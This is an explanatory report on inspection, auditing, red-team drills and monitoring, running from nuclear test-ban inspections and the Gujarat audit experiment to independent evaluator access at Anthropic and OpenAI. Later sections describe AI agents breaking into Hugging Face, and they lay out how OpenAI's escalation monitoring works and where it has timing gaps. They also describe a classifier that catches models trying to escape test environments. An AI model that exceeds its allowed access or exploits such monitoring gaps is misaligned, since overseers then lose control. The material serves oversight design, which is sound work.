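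In November and December 2014 the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization (CTBTO) held a five-week inspection exercise near the Dead Sea in Jordan. In the scenario, sensors had picked up a suspicious tremor in a fictional country, and inspectors had to establish whether a nuclear test had caused it. The organisers shipped about 150 tonnes of equipment, involved more than 200 experts, and used 15 of the 17 search techniques that the treaty permits. They simulated some of the evidence because no real nuclear test had taken place.

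The evaluation found progress since the previous large exercise, in Kazakhstan in 2008, and the CTBTO set up a programme of training and development to address the remaining weaknesses. It planned the next full exercise for Sri Lanka in 2025, eleven years after the one in Jordan, a gap long enough that many of the people who learned from one exercise may have left before the next.

Speed matters in these searches because the evidence decays. Xenon-133, a radioactive gas that can leak from an underground nuclear explosion, decays by half about every five days, so only about 2 per cent remains after 30 days. A team that arrives a month after the explosion could have full access to the site and still fail to detect the gas.

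### Early detection as a deterrent

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uses its main inspection rights routinely. Under its standard agreement with states that have renounced nuclear weapons, it aims to promptly detect any diversion of nuclear material to weapons and to deter diversion through the risk of early detection. The agency can't measure how many diversions it has deterred, so it sets targets for detection.

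One of the International Atomic Energy Agency's targets is based on a "significant quantity", roughly the amount of material from which somebody could make a bomb. This is 8 kilograms of plutonium or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. Another target is to detect the diversion of fresh plutonium or highly enriched uranium within a month, of material in spent fuel within three months, and of low-enriched uranium within a year. These periods reflect how long a state would need to turn each material into a weapon.

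Inspectors can then work out how much to check. Suppose a store holds N containers and a diverter would have to empty d of them to obtain a significant quantity. If the inspectors accept a probability β of missing the diversion, they need to open about

n = N × (1 − β^(1/d))

containers, chosen at random. With 200 containers of 2 kilograms of plutonium each, a diverter would have to empty four. For a 90 per cent chance of finding at least one empty container, the inspectors must open 88, while a 50 per cent chance takes only 32. But a diverter could instead take 40 grams from every container. No container would then be empty, so inspectors also have to weigh or measure some of them precisely.

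These figures measure the agency's performance, but a government's decision also depends on what it expects to happen if it is caught. Still, an evaluator can test them, unlike the claim that "our audits deter misreporting".

The IAEA can also ask for a special inspection, outside the routine schedule, if it thinks a state's information is inadequate. It has rarely done so. Romania invited one in 1992. In February 1993 the agency asked to visit two suspected nuclear waste sites in North Korea, after the agency's measurements conflicted with the country's account of its plutonium. North Korea refused, and in March it announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty. On 1 April the agency's board reported North Korea to the UN Security Council.

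The request didn't get inspectors into the sites, but other governments inferred from the refusal that something was probably wrong. An audit right can therefore have some value even if the other side blocks it, as long as the inspector can publicise the refusal and somebody is prepared to respond.

### Who audits the auditor

Inspectors who gain entry may still write false reports. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) describes a two-year experiment on this problem in the Indian state of Gujarat. The state required heavily polluting plants to have yearly environmental audits, but each plant chose and paid its own auditor, so an auditor who reported bad results risked losing the client.

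The researchers worked with the state's pollution regulator and 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. They randomly assigned about half of the plants to a new system and left the others to hire auditors as before. Under the new system:

- the researchers assigned auditors to plants at random;
- a central fund paid the auditors a fixed fee;
- independent engineers repeated a random sample of the auditors' measurements, a procedure called back-checking;
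- in the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7 per cent of plants broke the limit for particulates, the dust and soot from their chimneys, but independent measurements showed that 59 per cent did. The auditors' readings clustered just below the limit. Across all the pollutants, 29 per cent of readings under the old system falsely showed that a plant complied, and the new system cut such false reports by about 80 per cent.

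Emissions from plants under the new system also fell by 0.21 standard deviations, or about a fifth of the typical spread between plants, and the worst polluters made the largest cuts. Because the researchers had assigned plants at random, they could use the other plants to estimate V₀.

Auditors who worked under both systems at the same time reported more honestly at the plants where the researchers had assigned and paid them, so the improvement came from the auditors' incentives rather than from hiring better people. But the experiment changed several incentives at once, so it doesn't show how much random assignment would achieve without back-checks. Gujarat's regulator adopted random assignment in 2015.

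Gujarat audited every one of these plants every year, but the old auditors exposed at most 7 of every 59 violations of the particulate limit, even if every plant they reported was a true violator. That puts s, the detection probability in the inspection game, at about 12 per cent. In the earlier example, no audit rate could deter falsification once s fell below 20 per cent.

### Access to AI companies

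Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) announced employee-like access for a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier AI models. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), six METR staff received company equipment and workspace. Anthropic can't veto METR's reports, but it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

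Those redactions can still remove a lot of evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research, disclosed that Anthropic could redact any non-public information and had removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR could freely share its broadest conclusions about risk and publish a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, so readers at least know roughly what is missing.

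The access did let METR check a public statement against a private one. In August Anthropic had told the public that AI was speeding up its research, but "not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version of the same report, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two and said that a factor above two was plausible, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two".

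OpenAI took a more limited approach. Its *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from 16 November 2026, named four organisations: METR; Apollo Research, which studies deception by AI models; Transluce, a nonprofit research lab; and Goodfire, which analyses the internal workings of models. Each has its own agreement. METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, while Goodfire will work mainly for OpenAI's own researchers and publish some of its findings.

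Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the most detailed terms. For six weeks from early December, Transluce's staff can use a handful of models, read their raw reasoning, and review selected internal evaluations. OpenAI approves the staff beforehand and decides on requests for further access, but Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI declined. Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. The Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full report and hear any disputes.

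Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working inside OpenAI for four months. Apollo will publish two reports. According to terms quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), OpenAI can ask for confidential evidence to be redacted, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what an employee tells it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can disclose that OpenAI declined.

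An earlier inquiry at OpenAI was narrower still. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, two METR staff and a contractor from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that OpenAI restricted the inquiry to events between 26 June and 13 July and excluded earlier incidents during training, OpenAI's own investigation and its plans for preventing a repeat.

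OpenAI had planned for two days, but invited the team back twice after it questioned how the data had been selected and whether they were complete. The team's private report contained over 100 raw extracts from the agents' reasoning, and OpenAI allowed 30 of them in the public version. METR stated that, apart from removals noted in the report, OpenAI had removed nothing else important to its conclusions.

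| | METR at Anthropic | OpenAI's embedded assessors | METR and Redwood at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | Risk assessment, with employee-like access | A separate topic for each assessor | Agents' behaviour in one incident |
| Duration | Ongoing | Six weeks for Transluce, four months for Apollo | Six days over three visits |
| Payment | METR's policy is to take no fee | None for Transluce, but OpenAI covers computing costs | No fee, but about $400,000 in free use of models |
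| Redaction | Non-public information, in the November assessment | Confidential information, including evidence | Non-public information |
| Right to publish | Yes, without a company veto | Yes, but Transluce can't report on internal-only models | Yes, including the terms of the inquiry |

None of these matches METR's description of a full investigation. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR wants investigators to be able to run every model involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data. METR expects this to take weeks or months.

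### Critics and replies

Altman had promised "employee-like access" in September. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, said in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that the assessors' scopes were very narrow, only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees, and none could read the company's internal messages. If an employee without prior approval contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, which could discourage anyone who wants to report a problem privately.

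OpenAI replied that no standards exist for embedded assessments and that it expects to deepen the relationships. It said assessors can ask to speak to other employees and seek official confirmation of what they learn informally. Tomek Korbak, one of three safety employees OpenAI had fired, called the September pledge an overpromise that the company wanted to "quietly walk back". Mowshowitz agrees that OpenAI has fallen short of the pledge, but welcomes the programme because nobody forced the company to start it. Transluce itself says its access isn't "employee-level", and plans a broader assessment in early 2027.

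Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR has too few staff and lacks independence, and that Anthropic could revoke any authority it has. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a shared research centre that hosts some of those employees. Gyges thinks an accountant with similar ties would have to withdraw from an audit. Bank supervisors, to whom Amodei had compared embedded evaluators, have legal powers that METR lacks.

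One reply is that outsiders miss too much if they arrive only when a model is finished. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a final version could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, because its causes arose much earlier in development. An imperfect inspector inside the company may therefore find more than an independent one outside it. METR also discloses its terms in more detail than many auditors do. For its review of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, METR (2026) published both the original and updated versions, with an appendix on the differences.

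Gujarat's experience supports the critics on incentives. AI companies don't pay METR or Transluce a fee, which removes one pressure that corrupted the old audits, but they do choose their evaluators and decide whether to invite them back. An evaluator that depends on the next invitation has a reason to soften its report, even if it is honest and unpaid. METR acknowledged that during the OpenAI inquiry it knew its report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in future, and that this affected its judgement calls on drafting and redaction, though it stands by its conclusions.

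Developers could copy more of the Gujarat system. An independent body could hold a common fund, assign evaluators to companies by lottery, and send a second team to repeat a random fifth of the tests. Irene Solaiman, policy chief at Hugging Face, has said that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access, according to EconoTimes. The main obstacle is that few organisations have the necessary skills, so the lottery would have few evaluators to choose from.

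### The European Union's powers

The EU's AI Act gives a public authority access that a company can't lawfully withdraw. The AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks. The Commission can demand documents and information from a model's developer. If these are insufficient, or if it needs to investigate a systemic risk, the AI Office can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can ask for access through the model's programming interface or by other technical means, including the source code.

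The Commission can also require a developer to reduce a risk, or to restrict or withdraw a model. It can fine a developer up to 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for refusing access or supplying false information as well as for breaking the underlying rules. A company with revenue of $20 billion a year could be fined up to $600 million. But the articles on general-purpose models don't expressly allow officials to enter a developer's offices, so the Office relies heavily on the developer to hand over the right files.

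The duties on developers of new models began in August 2025, but the Commission's enforcement powers took effect only on 2 August 2026. Four months of enforcement is too short to judge how the Office behaves when a developer resists. An evaluator can ask the Office how many requests it has sent, how many answers arrived complete and on time, and whether its staff have ever used the access powers to test a model. If the Office has sent no formal requests, a trial request to a cooperative developer would at least show whether its staff and systems are ready.

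### A test of access

An evaluator can test an audit right by making an unannounced request under it. The company should agree in advance that a test will happen within, say, six months, and someone outside the company should pick the date at random. The evaluator should also write the list of requests before discussing with the company what it is likely to allow. Otherwise the evaluator may ask only for what they expect to get.

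The list might have 20 requests, such as every transcript that a monitor flagged on a randomly chosen day, the log of training jobs for a given week, earlier drafts of a published safety report, and an interview with an engineer whom the company hasn't approved. Some requests should be sensitive enough that the company would prefer to refuse them. As in a challenge inspection, the company may offer restricted access instead, and the evaluator should record whether that access answers the original question.

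Evaluators should measure access time from when they make a request to when they can read the first usable file, because a company can acknowledge a request within minutes and then take weeks to fulfill it. They should then compare that time with how long the company keeps the evidence. If a company deletes its detailed logs after 30 days and access takes 35, the evaluator will find no detailed logs from before the request.

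The company should also produce a cryptographic fingerprint of the relevant logs within an hour of the request. This is a short code that changes if anyone alters the files, so the evaluator can later check that nobody edited them while lawyers were negotiating. It serves the same purpose as the vehicle records in a challenge inspection, although it can't show what somebody deleted before the request.

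**Completeness.** To judge whether a company has handed over everything, the evaluator needs to know in advance about some of the records that should be there. It might learn of them from cloud computing bills, staff interviews or its own earlier use of the model. If the company supplies 34 of 40 known records, the evaluator can estimate that about 15 per cent of the whole set is missing. Even if the company supplies all 40, up to about 7 per cent of the set could be missing, at 95 per cent confidence. Both figures assume that the known records are typical. Records that outsiders know about are harder to hide, so the true share missing may be higher.

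The evaluator should record every refusal, the reason given, and the result of any appeal. The record should also include requests that the evaluator dropped after an informal hint. If a company grants 17 of 20 requests but refuses the three that concern its newest internal model, an 85 per cent success rate would overstate access to the model that matters most.

**Freedom to publish.** The evaluator can compare the draft report with the version that the company permits. Another expert with access to both should judge whether a reader of the public version could still check the main conclusions. If the company says it redacts only secrets, the evaluator can test this with pairs of short draft reports that contain equally sensitive details, where one reaches a favourable conclusion and the other an unfavourable one. If the company repeatedly cuts more from the unfavourable drafts, it is probably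 protecting its reputation as well as its secrets. The evaluator should also record how long the company delays publication, since OpenAI can request delays. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company wants time to fix problems before the findings are published.

The evaluator should repeat the test after publishing something the company disliked. If the first request took two days and the next takes three weeks, or the company declines to renew the contract, other evaluators will notice and may write more cautiously.

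## What red-team drills measure and what they miss

A red-team drill tests a company's security plan by trying to get past the people and equipment that carry it out. According to a 2026 background paper from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), mock attacks on power plants still uncover weaknesses that inspectors can't readily see in the plants' written plans, even after years of repeated exercises.

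### Designing a drill

The organisers of a drill decide what resources the attackers have, how much they know, who supplies them, whether to warn the defenders and how to score the result, and each decision can change the outcome. A red team with one afternoon to enter a server room might get in one time in ten, while the same people with a month to prepare and a contractor's badge might get in half the time. Both figures would be correct for the adversary the organisers assumed, so a success rate means little without a description of that adversary.

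Two American programmes made these choices very differently. In the NRC's force-on-force exercises, a mock attack force armed with lasers and blank ammunition tries to sabotage a nuclear power plant. In covert checkpoint tests, government investigators pose as airline passengers and try to carry dummy weapons or explosives past the screeners.

| Choice | Nuclear exercises in 2025 | Checkpoint tests in 2015 |
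|---|---|---|
| Attackers' resources | Those in the NRC's standard definition of the threat | Whatever a passenger can carry or hide |
| Attackers' knowledge | Inspectors tour the site and study its defences before they write the scenario | Undisclosed |
| Warning | The plant knows the dates weeks ahead | None |
| Success for the attackers | They simulate destroying a complete set of vital equipment | They get the item through |
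| Who supplies the attackers | The nuclear industry, under NRC supervision | The Department of Homeland Security |

### Mock attacks on nuclear plants

Before September 2001 the NRC tested each plant about once every eight years. It now does so every three years, as Congress has required since 2005. The "design basis threat" defines the assumed adversary by listing the numbers, weapons, equipment and tactics that a plant must be able to defeat. Guards in the exercise try to keep the attackers away from a "target set", the smallest combination of equipment whose loss would probably damage the reactor core or the spent fuel. A second guard force protects the plant during the exercise.

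In 2025 the NRC ran 33 exercises at 18 sites, according to its *Report to Congress on the Security Inspection Program for Commercial Power Reactors*. It judged 30 effective, two ineffective and one marginal, meaning the attackers destroyed part of a target set before the guards stopped them. Two failures in 33 is 6 per cent, but with so few exercises the underlying rate could be about 1 to 20 per cent. From 2018 to 2025, the yearly number of ineffective exercises was 1, 1, 0, 1, 2, 1, 0 and 2. The NRC rated all of these failures as having very low security significance.

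These figures describe the industry better than they describe any one plant. A plant that passes both of its exercises could still have a failure probability as high as 78 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence, and its next test is three years away.

Plants used to do much worse. By 1998 the NRC had tested 57 plants, and mock attackers achieved their goal at 27 of them, according to Edwin Lyman, a nuclear safety specialist at the Union of Concerned Scientists and a longstanding critic of the NRC. In *The NRC is Regulating Nuclear Security like it's September 10, 2001* (2026), he agrees that security has improved significantly since then. The two sets of results aren't strictly comparable, because the NRC has also changed the assumed adversary and the way it runs the exercises.

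### How realistic the attacks are

GAO auditors who watched three of these inspections reported in 2006 that the guards had advantages they wouldn't have in a real attack. The NRC gave plants 8 to 12 weeks' notice, and the attackers usually struck soon after the agreed start time. At one site, an employee on a safety walk made gestures that may have revealed the targets. At another, guards could watch the attackers getting into position. Power Magazine explains that plants need notice for safety and to arrange two sets of guards, so some of the advantage is hard to avoid.

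The guards could also exploit the drill's limit on the number of attackers. At one plant GAO visited, once guards had accounted for the maximum number of attackers in the design basis threat, they left outdoor posts covering a gap the attackers had made in the perimeter. A larger group of real attackers could have come through that gap. The NRC couldn't validate the plant's defences in two of the three scenarios, and the owner told GAO it spent $37 million on improvements before passing a second inspection six months later.

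GAO also found that exercises ended as soon as the guards stopped the attack, so when the outer defences worked, the inner ones were not tested.

The assumed adversary was open to dispute. While NRC staff were revising the threat in 2003, the Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's lobbying group, objected to the size of the vehicle bomb and to several weapons. The staff reduced the bomb to the size the institute had proposed and removed some of the weapons. The NRC's commissioners then removed two more that the staff had wanted to keep. NRC officials denied making changes solely because of industry views, and the commissioners argued that private guards can't reasonably defend against every threat. GAO accepted this as a legitimate judgement but criticised the lack of explicit criteria for making it. A plant could pass every exercise without showing that it could survive an attack with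 the excluded weapons.

The NRC is now giving plants more control over the drills. In April 2026 its commissioners let plants help write the scenarios, subject to NRC approval, and decided that after the current cycle ends in 2028, plants will run the exercises and the agency will only observe (Safford, 2026, *Staff Requirements*). *Recommendations for Revising the Security Baseline Inspection Program* (King, 2026) had proposed the change to scenario writing but not the end of NRC-led exercises. It also described a cap on how many features of the threat one scenario can combine, using a scoring method that the industry is developing. Inspectors will stop testing some tactics that are hard to simulate fairly.

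Jeremy Groom, a senior NRC official, defended the changes in Nuclear News' *NRC approves overhaul of FOF inspections, baseline security programs* (2026). He argued that plant staff know their buildings better than the regulator, so their involvement will make scenarios more realistic. The NRC will also stop labelling exercises "effective" or "ineffective", which Groom expects to replace a win-or-lose mentality with an interest in learning. Lyman objects that plants will be able to bias the exercise in their favour. King's paper acknowledges some of the risks, including uneven scenarios and a perception that plants are less accountable for fixing what goes wrong.

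People who will be penalised for losing a drill have a reason to argue for an easier scenario, but without a score nobody can tell whether plants are improving. The NRC could have kept scoring the drills without penalising losses.

### Covert tests at airport checkpoints

In June 2015 ABC News reported, citing officials briefed on the results, that Homeland Security testers had got dummy weapons or explosives past airport screeners in 67 of 70 attempts. In one case, screeners patted down a tester who had set off an alarm and still missed a fake explosive taped to his back. If the 70 attempts were a random sample, the true failure rate would probably be between about 88 and 99 per cent, but the testers may have concentrated on methods or airports where they expected to succeed.

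Jeh Johnson, the Secretary of Homeland Security, replied that such numbers "never look good out of context" (The Christian Science Monitor, *Changes at TSA following Homeland Security airport probe*). He ordered new screening procedures, training for all screeners and a re-evaluation of the equipment. The acting head of TSA, which runs the checkpoints, lost his post. In September the department's inspector general, John Roth, described tests at eight airports and told Congress that "layers of security" were "simply missing" (The Washington Times, 2015).

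Two years later, a source familiar with another round of tests told ABC that screeners, equipment or procedures had failed more than half the time. Asked whether the rate was 80 per cent, the source replied, "You are in the ballpark" (Kerley and Cook, 2017, *TSA fails most tests in latest undercover operation at US airports*). A fall from 96 to roughly 80 per cent might reflect better screening, but different testers, airports or hiding places could also explain it. The inspector general's public summary of the 2017 round gave the number of recommendations (eight) but no failure rate (DHS OIG, 2017). *Vulnerabilities Continue to Exist in TSA's Checked Baggage Screening* (DHS OIG, 2022) reported further vulnerabilities found through covert tests.

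TSA was also slow to act on its own tests. In 2015 it set up a process for fixing system-wide weaknesses, but four years later it had "not yet resolved any identified security vulnerabilities", according to a GAO report quoted in Defense Daily's *GAO Finds Mixed Results In TSA's Covert Testing Efforts*. Drills improve security only if someone fixes the weaknesses they find and then tests the fixes.

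### Success rates and the number of attempts

The checkpoint results seem hard to reconcile with the rarity of attacks. If screeners miss nearly everything, why don't attackers take advantage? The expected number of successful attacks is

S = N × r

where N is the number of attempts and r is the chance that an attempt succeeds. A drill estimates r but not N, because the testers attack on orders.

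N may be low because few people want to attack an aircraft, or because would-be attackers overestimate the screeners or fear other defences. Checkpoint tests don't measure the two improvements since 2001 that the security specialist Bruce Schneier told Newsweek were the most important: stronger cockpit doors and passengers who know to fight back (Rahmanan, 2026, *An ode to America's most useless federal agency*).

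Lowering r, the red team's success rate, doesn't always deter more attackers. Suppose every attacker goes ahead if the chance of success seems to be above 70 per cent. Better training that cuts r from 96 to 80 per cent will deter nobody, though it will stop more of those who try. A further cut to 60 per cent will deter everyone, provided they hear about it. An evaluator who knows only the drill results can't tell which improvement mattered more.

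An average success rate can also mislead when attackers choose where to attack. If nine checkpoints each stop 60 per cent of attempts and a tenth stops 10 per cent, the average is 55 per cent. An attacker who can identify the weak checkpoint has a 90 per cent chance of getting through.

### Randomised patrols at Los Angeles airport

Researchers faced this problem at Los Angeles International Airport, where police have used a program called ARMOR since August 2007 to decide when to set up checkpoints on the roads into the airport and where to send dog teams. The program is based on an inspection game with a committed inspector. It assumes that an attacker will watch the patrols before choosing a target, so it randomises the schedule while covering the more valuable targets more often.

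Taylor, Kiekintveld, Western and Tambe (2010), in *A Framework for Evaluating Deployed Security Systems*, asked how to tell whether ARMOR made the airport safer. The usual tests in computer science, such as a program's speed or whether its answer is provably optimal, may be largely irrelevant to that question. They proposed combining partial evidence from sources including mathematical analysis, simulations, experiments with human players, security experts' opinions and field records.

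Simulations depend on guesses about what attackers want, and volunteers in a laboratory may not think like terrorists. Experts can judge whether a schedule looks predictable, but they don't see the attackers who stayed away. If police seize more weapons after adopting ARMOR, they may be searching better places, or more people may be carrying weapons.

An evaluator can still ask, without estimating N, whether an attacker who studied the new schedule would do worse than one who studied the old one. If the answer is yes under many different assumptions about the attacker's aims, the police have a good reason to prefer the new schedule, though they still won't know how many attacks it prevents.

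### Displacement to easier targets

Drills at one site also miss risk transfer, the shift of attacks to other targets, which Morral and Brian Jackson discuss in their RAND paper.

Suppose ten attackers a year each choose whichever of two sites gives them the better chance of success. The chance is 60 per cent at site A and 50 per cent at site B, so all ten attack A and six succeed. The guards at A then improve until only 20 per cent of attacks there would succeed. Drills at A show that the success rate has fallen by two-thirds, but the attackers move to B, where five succeed. The improvement has prevented one successful attack a year, rather than the four it would have prevented if the attackers had stayed at A. If a successful attack on B does twice as much harm as one on A, the total harm has risen.

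Lyman cites the 9/11 Commission's finding that al-Qaeda operatives considered crashing a plane into a nuclear plant near New York. They decided against it partly because they mistakenly thought the airspace around the plant was defended. A drill would have found no air defence, but the attackers' belief in one helped protect the plant, and they attacked other targets instead.

To look for displacement, an evaluator should list the other routes open to the same adversary and run drills on those too. If the second-best route is almost as easy as the best one was, strengthening the best one will achieve little.

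### Whether to publish failures

Publishing a failed drill can weaken the deterrent. In the earlier inspection game, where a violation gained 10 if undetected and lost 40 if caught, the threshold for deterrence was a 20 per cent chance of being caught. If staff believe that a monitor catches half of all violations, they will comply. If the company then publishes a drill in which the monitor caught only 10 per cent, a violation becomes worth 5 on average until the company fixes the monitor. Publishing how the testers succeeded would do further damage by showing others what to try.

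However, outsiders can't check a secret result, and the organisation that failed is under less pressure to improve. In 2015 Roth told Congress that the failures had not surprised TSA, because its own covert tests had produced similar ones (Defense Daily, *TSA's Own Covert Testing Showed Failures, DHS IG Says*). Yet TSA's acting head lost his post and Johnson announced his changes only after the results leaked. Roth's office told Congress that effective oversight depends on "detailed, balanced and public reports" (DHS OIG). Even after the publicity, screeners were still failing most tests two years later.

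Secrecy can keep drill results from the people who need them. In 2025 the inspector general's red team raised concerns about checkpoint screening, including whether scanners could detect threats in shoes after the department let passengers keep them on. The department classified a key finding as Top Secret and let only 13 people see it, none of them TSA leaders. CBS News' *A security warning, buried* reports that TSA still hadn't formally responded in March 2026, nearly five months after the final report. Kristi Noem, then the secretary, had testified that the department had carried out all the recommendations, but the inspector general had received no evidence of this. IBTimes UK's *Watchdog Claims Kristi Noem Ended Shoes-Off Rule Despite TSA Warning* reports that the department disputes his claims about the shoe policy.

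Most agencies publish some information about their drills and withhold the rest. For the 2015 checkpoint tests, the inspector general published a one-page summary without the number of tests, the airports or the results, and gave the full report to TSA and congressional committees (DHS OIG, 2015, *Covert Testing of the Transportation Security Administration's Passenger Screening Technologies and Processes*). The NRC has published more, including how many exercises it ran, how many failed and what counts as failure, but it conceals each plant's weaknesses and the exercise schedule. This let the public follow the trend without telling attackers which plant to attack. King expects the annual report to change once inspectors stop making formal judgements, so that record may soon end.

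Another compromise is to delay publication until someone has fixed the weakness. The organisation should set a deadline in advance, perhaps 90 days, and publish the failure rate then even if the repair is late. Otherwise it could keep a result secret indefinitely by never finishing the repair.

### Lessons for AI developers

An AI developer can run similar drills on its own organisation. A tester might play an employee who tries to start an unapproved training run, smuggle out a dummy file labelled as model weights, or get a release approved with a safety test missing. The main risk is that the developer will design an adversary its safeguards can already handle. To avoid this, someone outside the teams under test should decide what access, time and inside help the tester has before hearing what those teams think they can defend against.

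Staff shouldn't know the drill's date or how many attempts to expect, or they may relax after catching the last one, as the guards did at the nuclear plant. A few people need to know so that they can stop the drill if it endangers real systems or a real incident begins. The tester should also carry written proof of permission.

The drill should continue after the first check blocks an attempt. Suppose a tester makes 20 attempts to obtain a dummy file, and the first check stops 14 of them. If the second check stops the other six, its failure rate could still be as high as 39 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. If the organisers also let the 14 blocked attempts proceed to the second check and it stops those as well, that upper limit falls to 14 per cent.

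Contractors, cloud providers and recently acquired offices may offer easier routes to the same file, so the company should test them too. It should decide beforehand who will receive the results, and include the people who can fix each safeguard. Even a tester who gets past every guard doesn't learn whether executives would halt a project, so leaders need a different exercise, the decision drill.

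A developer that publishes its drill results could follow the NRC's older practice and report the number of attempts, the number that succeeded, the kind of adversary and the share of weaknesses it has since fixed. It should keep the definitions the same from year to year. If it makes the scenarios easier, it should also run some of the old ones, so that readers can tell whether security improved or the test got easier.

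## Testing monitors and escalation with planted cases

Red-team drills take place a few times a year, but the people who handle a monitor's alerts must be ready on every shift for something that almost never happens. Psychologists have found that people miss far more targets when targets are rare. An evaluator can measure how often alert handlers miss a case by planting harmless cases in their normal work and following each one to the end.

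### Why people miss rare events

Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner published the best-known experiment in 2005, in *Rare items often missed in visual searches*. Volunteers looked for tools in pictures made to resemble X-rayed luggage. They missed 7 per cent of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, 16 per cent when one in ten did, and 30 per cent when one in a hundred did. Researchers call this the prevalence effect. In later experiments, untrained people have missed 40 per cent or more of rare targets, according to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*.

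Training doesn't stop people from missing a larger share of targets when targets are rare. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into the normal work of a hospital's breast screening service over nine months. They planted the cases slowly enough to keep cancer rare in the radiologists' daily work. The radiologists missed 30 per cent of the planted cancers. When six radiologists later read the same 100 cases in a single session, they missed 12 per cent. They also knew the session was a study, which may have made them more careful. Airport security officers show the same effect, as do drivers watching for road hazards (*Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*).

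Researchers disagree about why people miss more targets when targets are rare. One explanation is that people who rarely find anything get used to answering "no" and do so too quickly. *Activation thresholds, not quitting thresholds, account for the low prevalence effect* argues that in moving displays, people instead need stronger evidence before they respond. *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (Dewis, Hout and colleagues, 2026), a study of 60 people, attributes most of the misses to drifting attention.

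Wolfe's group tried seven ways to improve the detection of rare targets, including forcing people to answer more slowly and having two people search together. Only one worked, which was to give people short bursts of searching in which targets were common and they learned whether they had been right. It also raised the number of false alarms. Paying people more for finding rare targets helps, but *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* found that rarity had a stronger influence than reward.

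### False weapons in airport X-rays

Many airports plant cases every day using threat image projection (TIP), software that adds a recorded X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb to the image of a real passenger's bag. Many countries require TIP (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022, *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*). Airports use the results to identify screeners who miss too many of the planted images.

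For a few bags in every hundred, the software picks a threat from a library of images, which shows many items from different angles, and adds it to the image of the bag. If the screener raises the alarm, the software displays a message that the threat was fictional, and the screener checks the real bag again. If the screener lets the bag through, the software displays a message that they missed the threat.

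The screener's score is the share of projected threats they catch. A screener who stopped every bag would score 100 per cent, so supervisors also need to know how often each screener stops bags with nothing projected into them. A precise score also requires many results. A screener who catches 80 of 100 projected threats could have a true detection rate from about 71 to 87 per cent, and if the software projects a threat into one bag in fifty, collecting those 100 results takes 5,000 bags.

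The evidence that TIP improves detection is mostly indirect. TIP supplies more targets and immediate feedback, the combination that worked for Wolfe's group. But threats are still rare at one bag in fifty, and Wolfe's volunteers missed 16 per cent of targets even when one picture in ten contained a target. In breast screening, *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting test cases did not improve sensitivity over having the images screened twice.

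Planted images can also look fake. When Riz à Porta and colleagues asked screeners to rate a representative sample of TIP images, 24 per cent showed visible flaws from the editing. A screener who learns to spot the editing will score well without getting better at finding weapons, so airports also need covert tests with physical objects.

### OpenAI's escalation rule

In August 2026 OpenAI described how it monitors its models during training and testing. Detectors inspect a model's internal activity at every token (a word or part of a word) it generates, and pass anything suspicious to automated investigators that use more computing power. The investigators examine the model's actions, any written reasoning and the full sequence of events for signs of data theft, unauthorised access or attempts to defeat safeguards. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of the system flagging the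 activity.

If the system finds a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects them to pause the activity unless they can show conclusively within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

This rule is useful because doubt leads to a pause. In many organisations, an activity continues until somebody proves it dangerous, so a slow or confused investigation favours the violator. But people still have to carry out the pause under this rule, and OpenAI's account doesn't mention an automatic stop if nobody answers the page. The two half-hour periods also add up to an hour, long enough for a fast agent to take hundreds of actions.

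Anthropic built a faster system for a narrower set of cases. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that checks for models that aggressively probe or try to escape a test environment, or that unexpectedly obtain internet access. It blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. A false alarm therefore ends the task, whereas OpenAI's teams can clear an alert while the work continues.

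OpenAI estimates that monitoring its models takes roughly 20 per cent as much computing power as running them, though the figure varies widely between tasks.

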